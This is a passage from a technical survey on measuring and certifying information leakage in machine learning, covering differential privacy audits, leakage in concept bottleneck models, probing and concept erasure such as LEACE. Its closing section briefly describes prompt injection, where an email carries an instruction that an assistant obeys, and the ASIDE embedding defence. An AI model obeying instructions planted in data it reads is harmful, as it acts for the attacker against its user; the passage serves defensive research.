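| A record in a SISA shard | That shard's model | The vote |
| Closed data in FlexOlmo, no router tuning | The owner's expert and router vector | The router and later layers, when the model runs |
| Closed data in FlexOlmo, with router tuning | The same, and indirectly every router vector | Also during tuning |
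| Public data in FlexOlmo | All | Throughout training |

By contrast, GRAM, which chooses the weights to update by data label, lets some labelled data reach its shared core.

Even exact separation of data doesn't guarantee that an ability is absent, because the effect of a deletion depends on what the model can learn from the remaining data. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to remove news articles from the public data, yet the public model alone scored 76.0 on writing news, against 80.7 for the full system. In mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the full system 48.5.

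Separation also does not limit what an expert reveals while it is in use. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 mathematics documents by prompting models with the start of each. They extracted 1.6% of them from a model trained on the mathematics data, 0.7% from FlexOlmo, and 0.1% from a model that had never seen the data. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

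### How an audit tests a privacy proof

A privacy proof gives an upper limit on ε. An audit gives a lower limit by attacking the training procedure. The auditor picks a record, often called a canary, and trains models with and without it. An attack then looks at each model and guesses whether the canary was present. Let TPR be the share of models trained with the canary for which it answers "present", and FPR the share of the other models for which it does so. The models that get this answer form one of the sets A in the definition, so TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore

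ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Both rates are estimated from a limited number of models. If the attack were right once and never raised a false alarm, the estimated FPR would be zero and the formula would give an infinite ε. Auditors therefore use a lower confidence limit for TPR and an upper one for FPR. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) does the same for the answer "absent" and takes the larger of the two results.

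In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used this method to refute a published guarantee of ε = 0.21 with δ = 10⁻⁵. The guarantee was for Backpropagation Clipping, a system that classified handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. Their canary was a mislabeled digit with a checkerboard pattern drawn in its corner. They trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it, and guessed that a model had been trained with it when the model's loss on the canary was below 2.64.

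The test correctly detected the canary in 4,922 of the models trained with it and falsely detected it in 174 of the others. If the claim had been true, a test with 174 false alarms would have made at most about 216 correct detections. The lower confidence limit for correct detections was 4,491 per 100,000 and the upper limit for false alarms was 274 per 100,000, so ε > ln(0.0449/0.00274), or about 2.79, which is more than ten times the claimed value.

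The cause was a coding error. The loss averaged over the batch, so each example's gradient was already divided by the batch size when the program clipped it. The program then divided the sensitivity, the most that one example can change the sum, by the batch size again. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues calculate that training 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

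### Audits in 2026

Training a large language model thousands of times is infeasible, so auditors put many canaries into a single run. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 12 billion weights on company emails. They had a language model write 6,000 unusual but plausible texts as canaries, then added half to the training data and held out the rest. The attack measures how much fine-tuning raised the probability of each text.

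They repeated canaries up to 30 times, which tests what happens to a secret that several records share. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends repeating canaries for guarantees that cover all of one user's records. For some algorithms, the lower limit from a one-run audit can stay below the true ε, and *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines why.

Cebere and colleagues instead check the program's internal steps. They run it on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise. Then they run it on a neighbouring dataset with the same random seed, replacing the output of each noise step with the recorded one. Everything outside the noise steps should be identical in both runs, much as in a non-interference check, and the inputs to each noise step should differ by no more than the limit assumed in the program.

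The auditors found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. One was in Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, which calculates its batch size from the exact number of records, which can be private. They found none in JAX Privacy, which supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise, but that result doesn't cover the sampling code, which VaultGemma's developers wrote themselves. A clean result also covers only the datasets and program paths the auditors tried.

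Sometimes the proof describes a slightly different procedure from the one in the code. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that many proofs leave out the division by the batch size. If one dataset has four records and its neighbour has five, dividing by the expected batch size makes the noise 25% larger for the smaller dataset. An observer can detect this by comparing the noise across thousands of weights.

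They audited one training step of four published methods on datasets of this size, and all four leaked more than the limits in their proofs. Such tiny datasets exaggerate the problem, but the auditors' calculations indicate that three of the methods still exceed their limits with 60,000 images. VaultGemma's accounting should avoid this gap because it replaces the missing record with a blank, which keeps the number of records fixed.

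An audit that finds little leakage is weak evidence of privacy, because the result depends on the canaries. In some of Mitchell and colleagues' differentially private runs, their new canaries leaked while every older type gave an insignificant result. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that audit and proof can diverge widely. For ordinary DP-SGD, the best audits come within about 30% of the proven ε. When Modi and colleagues added a filter that discards unusual records during training, the audited ε fell to about zero, while the proven ε stayed the same. The filtered procedure may be more private than its proof shows, or the filter may only remove the canaries that current audits use. Until someone determines which, a certificate can rely only on the proven ε, and only if the code matches the proof.

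## Measurements of how much information crosses a boundary

A privacy audit estimates how much one record affected a training run. Researchers can also measure leakage inside a trained network, as the number of bits about one quantity that reach a part of the network that should not receive them. The architecture may limit that number, but a trained network can leak far less than the limit, and finding the actual amount requires measurement.

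### Two ways to count leaked bits

Mutual information is the average number of bits an observer learns about a secret from a program's output. Suppose the secret consists of two random bits, so it has four equally likely values. Program A outputs the first bit. Program B flips a fair coin, then outputs the whole secret on heads and a blank on tails. A always reveals one bit, and B reveals two bits half the time, so the mutual information is 1 bit for both.

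The two programs are not equally dangerous if an attacker gets one guess at the whole secret. Without any output, the guess is right a quarter of the time. With A's output it is right half the time, and with B's output it is right with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = ⅝. Geoffrey Smith proposed a measure of this risk in 2009, called min-entropy leakage:

L = log₂(V(X|Z) / V(X)), where V(X) = maxₓ p(x) and V(X|Z) = Σ_z p(z) · maxₓ p(x|z)

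Here X is the secret, Z is the output, and V is the chance that the best single guess is right. L is log₂2, or 1 bit, for A and log₂2.5, or about 1.32 bits, for B.

The two measures can differ greatly for longer secrets. Suppose one program always reveals the same 16 bits of a random 128-bit key, and another reveals the entire key one time in eight and otherwise outputs a blank. The mutual information is 16 bits in both cases. But an attacker's chance of guessing the key is 2⁻¹¹² with the first program and just over one in eight with the second. The second program's min-entropy leakage is about 125 bits.

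Mutual information is therefore the right measure of how much an observer learns over many uses, and min-entropy leakage is the right measure when one correct guess is enough to cause harm. Limiting the number of possible outputs bounds both. The leakage L is at most log₂|Z|, because V(X|Z) can never exceed |Z| · V(X). The studies of trained networks below all use mutual information or substitutes for it, so their results are little evidence about rare but complete disclosures.

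### Why a trained network is hard to measure

In a deterministic network with continuous activations, the mutual information between input and activations can be infinite. For example, if X is a real number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and a layer computes Z = 0.001X, the mutual information is infinite because anyone who knows Z exactly can recover every digit of X. The same is true for any nonzero weight, however small.

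Computers round numbers, which makes the mutual information finite but not more informative. If N test inputs all produce different activations, the mutual information over that test set is exactly log₂N, whatever the network has learned. If the activations are sorted into bins, the result depends on the number of bins. In the example, 1,000 equal bins give about 10 bits and a million give about 20.

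There are two common ways around this. Designers can add noise to the activations so that tiny differences no longer carry information, or researchers can measure information about a variable with few possible values, such as a class label. With 200 classes, a layer can contain at most log₂200 ≈ 7.6 bits of information about the label.

The number of samples also limits the measurement. David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved in 2020 that if a lower bound on mutual information must hold with high confidence for every distribution, N samples cannot raise it above the order of ln N. Suppose a channel copies its input exactly, and N observed messages are all different. As in the birthday problem, a source with only about N² equally likely messages would often produce N different messages too, and its entropy is just 2 log₂N bits. Because the bound must also hold for that source, it cannot be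 much higher than 2 log₂N bits, even if the real source has thousands of bits of entropy. For a million samples, the ceiling is about 40 bits.

Certifying that leakage is limited requires an upper bound on the information that crosses the boundary. A lower bound can prove that some information crosses, but a low value is no evidence that little does. The network might transmit only on inputs missing from the sample, or in a code that the estimator cannot detect. Samples cannot rule out either possibility unless the architecture or known noise in the channel limits how much information can cross.

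In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that depends on who is reading. They fix a family 𝒱 of predictors, for example all linear classifiers, and define the usable information in Z about Y as

I_𝒱(Z → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|Z)

where H_𝒱(Y|Z) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in 𝒱 can reach when it sees Z, and H_𝒱(Y) is the lowest loss without Z. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear classifiers, a well-encrypted species name has almost no usable information, although it still determines the species.

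Usable information is easier to estimate from samples when the family 𝒱 is small, but a certificate based on it supports a narrower claim. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with further processing, as when decrypting a message makes it readable. Low usable information at one layer therefore doesn't limit what later layers can extract, unless 𝒱 includes everything those layers could compute.

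### Room for a code in 112 concepts

Concept bottleneck models are the most studied case of information leaking across a boundary that designers meant to close. In principle, a user can read the list of named concepts and know everything the prediction depends on.

On the bird dataset, a list of answers can carry up to 112 bits, but naming one of the 200 species takes only 7.6. The limit therefore leaves ample room for the answers to encode the species instead of describing the bird, since eight of them would be enough. The part of the loss that penalises wrong concepts is what ties the answers to the bird's actual features.

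Continuous scores make a code even easier to hide. Suppose the score for "black wings" is 0.8137. It rounds to "yes", which may be correct, while the last three digits could stand for species number 137. Scores from 0.8001 to 0.8200 could identify all 200 species without changing the rounded answer. A real network doesn't need such a tidy code, because any consistent relation between the exact score and the species helps the label predictor, and gradient descent will strengthen it.

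Espinosa Zarlenga recounts that researchers reported the problem in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence an output, and found that even accurate concept predictors did not rely only on the relevant features. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* showed that continuous scores let the label predictor use information about other concepts or about the label itself.

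*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* gives a medical example of the harm leakage can cause. A model recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the listed concepts do not cover, so the model may learn to encode that information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly overwrites the information about spread as well.

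### What ordinary concept models retain

According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025), the standard design doesn't prevent a part of the representation from containing information beyond its concept. The loss rewards each part for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise anything else that part contains. In the extreme case, one part could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss perfectly.

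To test this, they withheld some known facts about each image from the concept list. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the task was to identify an object's shape, and the withheld facts included the colours of the floor and wall. They then trained one classifier to predict a withheld fact N from the true concepts C, and another to predict it from C together with the representation Z. Their leakage measure is the share of the uncertainty about N that Z removes beyond what C explains:

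(H(N|C) − H(N|C, Z)) / H(N)

The table gives this share averaged over the withheld facts the researchers treated as relevant to the task. The "penalised" model is their own design, with a strong penalty on extra information.

| Dataset | Leakage: ordinary network | Leakage: concept model | Leakage: penalised model | Accuracy: concept model | Accuracy: penalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
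| Shapes3D (object shapes) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On three of the five datasets, the concept model retained almost as much of the withheld information as a network with no concepts. It also retained information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, its representation removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which has no bearing on the shape. A certifier therefore can't assume that a network discards information the task doesn't require.

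A low leakage score can be misleading. With a weak penalty, leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, yet the model still identified every shape. The strongly penalised model identified only 30.1% of them, so the weakly penalised one must have received information about the shape from outside the concepts. The leakage measure did not detect this information because it covered only the colours of the floor and wall.

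### Scores for leakage about the label

Other measures look directly for extra information about the label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines a concepts-task leakage score for each concept i:

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

where cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ the model's score for it and y the label. A companion measure, the interconcept leakage score, detects concept scores that predict one another better than the true concepts do:

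ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the study averages them over all concepts. They detected a difference that accuracy missed between two models trained on computer-generated shapes. Both models predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should change nothing, one model stayed accurate and the other fell 67 percentage points short of a label predictor trained on the true concepts. The second model's predicted concept values had contained information that the true values lacked.

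Across models trained on the bird data, concepts-task leakage correlated with this loss of accuracy at 0.72 and interconcept leakage at 0.67, compared with 0.44 for an older measure. The correlations were weaker on images of skin lesions, at 0.49 and 0.41. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero.

A low average can hide a large leak from a single concept. If one of 112 concept scores fully revealed the species and the others leaked nothing, the average concepts-task score could not exceed 1/112, or about 0.009. Certifiers should therefore also check the largest concepts-task score for any single concept. Even that would miss a message split between two concepts. For example, if one concept score encodes a random bit and another encodes the same bit, flipped for half of the species, neither alone reveals anything about the species, but together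 they halve the number of candidates.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by treating all the concepts together. They measure

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

which is the information about the label that the scores add to the true concepts. In practice, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, and subtract the second classifier's loss from the first's.

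The estimate can be too high or too low because an imperfect classifier overstates the uncertainty that remains. A poor first classifier makes leakage look too high, and a poor second one makes it look too low. Makonnen and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 30 controlled levels of leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true level, but their size and stability depended on the type of classifier. Some were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most reliable.

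*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that doesn't require estimating bits. The researchers rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, then predict the label from the few with the weakest correlation. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the label better than the true values do, the scores contain extra information about the label. The researchers applied this and other tests to models that learned their concepts from a vision-language model instead of human labels, and found that a concept's accuracy did not reliably indicate its quality.

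### Information that goes around the concepts

All these scores depend on where the researcher measures. The energy-based concept model ECBM uses one encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and, until a user corrects something, to predict the label. The label information never has to pass through the concept scores, so a test of those scores alone could find almost no leakage in a model that bypasses its concepts entirely. Almudévar and colleagues instead measured the model's representation and found that, on Shapes3D, it removed 47.1% of the uncertainty about the withheld facts, slightly more than an ordinary network's representation did.

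Leakage measured in a model's representation can also overstate how much information reaches the label predictor. Some models convert their scores to yes/no answers before they predict the label. Almudévar and colleagues found 28.2% leakage in the representation of one such model on MPI3D, about the same as in the standard design, but the model's accuracy was only 24.2% because the conversion removed most of that information.

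Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a test in which the correct use of every concept is known. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, using a fixed rule that determines the type from features such as foot shape. In one condition, CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, supplied the concept labels. The standard type of model for such labels classified 71.9% of the robots correctly. After the researchers corrected all of its uncertain concepts, accuracy fell to 53.6%.

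To find out why, they replaced each concept score with the model's own yes/no answer, so that 0.83 became 1 and 0.2 became 0. No answer changed, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the model had been relying on the exact values. This check takes little enough compute to run on any trained concept model, and it examines the actual weights, but it can't detect a code in the yes/no answers themselves.

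Their experiments also show that information can be present but unreadable. The training data covered only six of ten foot designs, but a model that represents each concept with a vector still encoded whether the unfamiliar feet were pointed or flat. A small classifier recovered this with 99% accuracy when trained on robots with those designs, but with only 30% to 90% accuracy when trained on robots with the familiar ones. The concept model had the same difficulty and made little use of the information. An estimate of usable information therefore depends on the predictor's training data as well as on the family of predictors.

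### Training on shuffled concepts

Park tests for leakage by randomly shuffling the concept labels across images before training, so that a picture of a bear might receive the labels of a bicycle. The shuffled labels keep their overall statistics but contain no information about the image or its class. A model whose predictions depend on what the concepts mean should do no better than chance.

On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, chance is 1%:

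| Model | Accuracy after training on shuffled concepts |
|---|---|
| Label-free model (continuous scores) | 65.3% |
| Stochastic model (correlated concepts) | 5.0% |
| Hard model (yes/no concepts) | 1.0% |
| Park's latent-class model (yes/no concepts) | 1.0% |

In another of Park's experiments, the label-free model scored 64.8% with the correct concepts. The meaning of its concepts therefore contributed nothing measurable to its accuracy.

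The test requires a new training run, so, like a privacy audit, it provides evidence about the training procedure rather than a particular file of weights. It also covers only the settings the researcher tried, and its result may depend on the weight given to the concept loss. On CIFAR-10, lowering that weight from 3 to 0.1 raised the latent-class model's accuracy from 69.3% to 75.0%, while the accuracy of its concepts barely changed. Class information hidden in the concepts could cause such a rise. At the lower weight, correcting the concepts raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, to an average of 85.1% over a series of corrections, compared with a gain of about 15 points, to an average of 84.2%, at the higher weight. Leakage could explain the smaller gain, but so could the higher starting accuracy, which left less room for improvement. Repeating the shuffled test at several weights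 would help settle this.

### Remedies and their costs

Yes/no concepts remove the extra digits that can carry hidden information. They reduce accuracy only slightly when the concept list is nearly complete. With all 112 bird concepts, Park's hard model was 67.3% accurate and the soft version 67.5%. When the list omits something essential, as in the MPI3D experiment, accuracy collapses. This is also evidence that the boundary works, since a model that receives only the listed concepts should fail when they are insufficient.

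The penalty in Almudévar and colleagues' design works differently. For a yes/no concept, it pulls the score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the model adds Gaussian noise with variance 1. Write f(x) for the score before noise and g(c) for its target. The average penalty for one concept, converted to bits, is

E[(f(x) − g(c))²] / (2 ln 2)

The penalty is more useful to a certifier than the researchers' own leakage estimates because it is an upper bound. It equals the true leakage, I(Z; X | C), plus a term that cannot be negative, so the leakage can't exceed it as long as the noise stays on. The certifier can estimate the bound by averaging the penalty over new inputs and, if the scores have a fixed range, can also calculate a margin for sampling error.

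An average squared gap of 0.1 allows about 0.07 bits per concept, but this adds up to about 8.1 bits over 112 concepts, more than the 7.6 needed to identify a species. Because the bound limits only an average, it also permits a strong signal on rare inputs. In practice, the penalty removed all measured leakage on the two datasets of computer-controlled shapes, but on CIFAR-10 even the strong version reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

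A third approach limits how many concepts each decision can use. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) considers models that compute concept scores as a = Cz, where z is a list of d numbers describing the image and C has one row per concept. If C has rank d, which requires at least d concepts, the scores determine z completely. Any linear classifier on z then has an exact equivalent on the scores, even if the concepts are random words.

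Wang and Paschke replace the single layer with a decision tree. Each branching point has its own small set of concepts, and the probability of a class depends only on the branches that lead to it. They report that the tree is as accurate as a single layer with the same number of concepts and benefits less from random concepts. The tree removes a convenient route for leakage, but the scores are still continuous, so it doesn't limit the number of bits they can carry.

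### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to the goal of these remedies. He holds that accurate models need some leakage when the concept list is incomplete, and he proposes to allow "benign leakage" that meets two conditions. The extra part of the representation, R, should contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Each concept's own contribution should stay in a separate part that a user can change without disturbing the rest.

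To encourage this, he adds a loss that penalizes wrong labels when all the concepts have their true values. In one experiment, a bird classifier had 22 concept scores and 500 extra activations with no assigned meaning. It was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well. The classifier also responded well to corrections. For a typical species, its five most important inputs included 4.3 of the restricted model's top five, nearly the same overlap as between two restricted models trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

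These results show that corrections can still work in leaky models, though Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that some leaky models stop responding to them. They also make corrections a less reliable test for leakage. He trained an otherwise ordinary network with the same additional loss and treated 22 of its neurons as if they were concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections even though those neurons formed no bottleneck. Developers who train a model to respond well to corrections therefore cannot use those responses as evidence that information is confined to the concepts.

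The bird classifier's 500 extra activations (R) account for a gain of about 26 percentage points, and nobody knows what they represent. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to let an expert correct mistakes. But an accurate certificate for this model would have to say that predictions depend on R, not just on the named concepts. It would also need a separate bound on how much information R carries, which could be obtained, for example, by limiting R's size and adding noise.

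## Probes that look for information where it should be absent

A researcher can check whether a network's activations reveal one particular fact without interpreting every activation. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict the fact from the activations. The classifiers that Almudévar and colleagues trained to recover withheld facts from concept models were probes.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs and records the activations x at one layer, without changing the network's weights. A linear probe computes a score w·x + c, and the researcher fits w and c so that the score predicts the label. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy or AUROC on examples not used in training. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

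If a probe beats chance on unseen examples, the activations contain information about the label. Failure shows only that this kind of probe, with this much training data, did not find any.

Suppose two activations hold independent random bits, a and b, and the secret s is whether they differ. Whatever weights a linear probe gives to a and b, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, and the lowest loss it can reach comes from answering "50%" every time. A two-layer probe can compute

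ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, so it recovers the secret fully. Even a linear probe succeeds for someone who already knows b, because s = a when b = 0 and s = 1 − a when b = 1.

The choice of score also matters. A linear rule that outputs "different" whenever a + b exceeds ½ is right for three of the four combinations, so its accuracy is 75%, although the AUROC and the loss are both at chance.

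### Controls on the probe

A powerful probe can also mislead in the other direction, because it may learn a task mostly by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check. To test a probe that predicts parts of speech, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on this control task. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe may be memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

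Later work questioned the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the best model for that task only memorises each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. Activations that identify a word also determine its random label, so success on the control task may not come from the probe alone.

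A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would let the model recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

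A claim that information is absent, like a claim that a property persists, needs comparison with a model that never saw the data. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) probed image models after various attempts to remove training data. On one dataset, a linear probe scored 83.3% on a model retrained without the data, and a two-layer probe scored 86.7%, presumably because the probes could learn the distinction from general visual features alone. On a model that had only been fine-tuned to forget, the same types of probe scored 90.2% and 93.5%. The evidence that information remained is therefore the gap of about seven points between the models, not how far the scores were above chance.

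Control tasks guard against false alarms, but a probe that misses information is the greater danger when certifying that the information is absent. A sensible extra check is to plant the information in some activations, encoded in several ways, and confirm that the probe finds it.

### How much effort a probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed a hundred examples and the other ten thousand. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measure this effort in bits. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. Sending a label that the probe gave probability p takes −log₂p bits, and the description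 length is the total number of bits sent.

A set of 1,000 yes/no labels, half of them "yes", takes about 1,000 bits to encode if the activations don't help predict them. If a probe trained on the first 100 labels gives the right answer a probability of 99% from then on, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or about 113 bits. If the probe needs 500 labels to reach that level, the total is about 507 bits, even though its final accuracy is the same.

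*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses this measure to judge how well a method removed demographic information. A long description is better evidence of removal than low accuracy alone, but it has the same limitation. With the two random bits, a linear probe would need the full 1,000 bits, while a two-layer probe would need far fewer.

### Whether the network uses what the probe found

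A network can contain information that never affects its output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how the network's behaviour changed. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the task depended on it.

The result depends on how cleanly the method removes the property. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier, deleted the direction it used, and repeated this many times. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues reran the experiment on the language model BERT with parts of speech as the property. Twenty rounds of the older method removed 360 dimensions but still left some of the information, and the damage peaked at layer 6. Their method removed 17 dimensions, and the damage peaked at layer 11. Much of the earlier effect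 may therefore have come from deleting unrelated information.

They also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models. This raised the loss of a model with 7 billion weights from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69.

Amnesic probing is useful for testing a claim that an output does not depend on some property. It is less relevant to a claim that information is absent, because the network may still contain information it does not use, and later training could teach it to use that information.

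### What LEACE proves

LEACE combines a probe with a theorem about every probe of the same kind. Let X be the activations and Z a label with several classes. Belrose and colleagues prove that these statements are equivalent:

- Every class has the same mean activation, so E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i.
- Every activation has zero covariance with every class label.
- No linear predictor b + WX has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.

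Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For such a loss L, the average loss over several predictions is never below the loss at the average prediction. If the class means are equal, it follows that

E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + W·E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(b + W·E[X], Z)]

The last expression is the loss of a constant prediction, so no choice of W can improve on a constant.

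To make the means equal, LEACE applies

r(x) = x − A⁺PA(x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation, A rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and A⁺ reverses the rescaling. Of all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that achieve the guarantee, this one changes the activations least on average. For a yes/no label it removes at most one direction.

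The theorem covers linear predictors, convex losses, the edited layer and the population of inputs that supplied the means. In the example with two random bits, the mean of (a, b) is (½, ½) whether or not a and b differ. The activations therefore already meet the condition, so LEACE would leave them unchanged and the secret would remain fully recoverable. The rule that was right 75% of the time would also still work, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

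The theorem doesn't cover subgroups either. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance. A classifier could still predict people's professions with 77.3% accuracy, down from 79.3%. But the typical difference between women and men in how often it recognised their true profession fell only from 0.198 to 0.084. Women's and men's representations can have the same mean over all biographies but different means among nurses or surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes a guarantee over the whole population from one within each task label.

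The guarantee also does not extend to later layers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove one astronomical quantity from an early layer. The share of that quantity's variance that a new linear probe could explain fell from 0.903 to about zero. After the next attention step, the share was 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited network. The study could not determine whether the network had rebuilt the old representation or formed a different one.

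### Training around an eraser

Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained with such an eraser in place would learn to encode the information non-linearly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, observed this in an image model. Its task was to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and in the training pictures every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. They erased the background at layer 9 with LEACE while all the weights continued to train, then probed for the background in several ways:

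| Probe | AUROC for the background |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe, layer 9 | 0.44 |
| New linear probe, layer 9 | 0.59 |
| New non-linear probe, layer 9 | Above 0.98 |
| Linear probes at later layers | Recovered within two layers |

The mean activations for land and water were equal, but the correlations between activations still differed. The two random bits have the same structure, since their covariance is +¼ when they match and −¼ when they differ. A later ReLU layer can turn such a pattern back into one that a linear probe can read.

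When Fel and colleagues erased the background at the last layer instead, the non-linear probe failed too. They consider this real erasure with respect to the model's decision, because the probe was more powerful than the part of the network that uses that layer's output.

A fixed eraser can also become outdated. In a related experiment, Fel and colleagues penalised the network for relying on one fixed direction, and the network moved the background information to another direction. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that the geometric guarantee of an eraser fitted once can still hold but become "vacuous operationally". Its method refits the eraser every five epochs (passes through the training data). Certification requires fitting both the eraser and the probes to the final weights.

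### Erasure against non-linear probes

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls hiding information from all probes "largely an open problem". Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods by attacking the erased representations with several non-linear probes. With the best earlier method, probes still predicted gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points above chance in the main comparisons. Their method, Obliviator, minimises a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent, and it brought the probes close to chance.

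*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) adds a theorem about an encoder that turns the activations X into a new representation Z, and a decoder that tries to rebuild X from Z and the attribute C. If Z is independent of C, no probe of any kind can recover C from it. If the decoder also rebuilds X perfectly, Z keeps everything else in X. On biographies encoded with BERT, the method kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy near chance, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator.

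Simai and colleagues state that training may not reach the ideal the theorem describes. The theorem also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, but profession and gender are correlated in the biographies. As with mutual information, samples alone cannot prove independence, so in practice the evidence is again that the probes failed to find the attribute. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

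### Separating instructions from data

Sometimes the information should be present, and a probe can check that training has not removed it. An email assistant, for example, should follow its user's instructions and treat the emails as data. In a prompt injection attack, someone sends an email that contains an instruction, and the assistant obeys it. An ordinary language model gives a word the same embedding (its initial vector) whether the word appears in the user's instructions or in an email, so it has to infer from context which text to obey.

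Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each word two embeddings. Instructions keep the usual vector, and data get the same vector rotated by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

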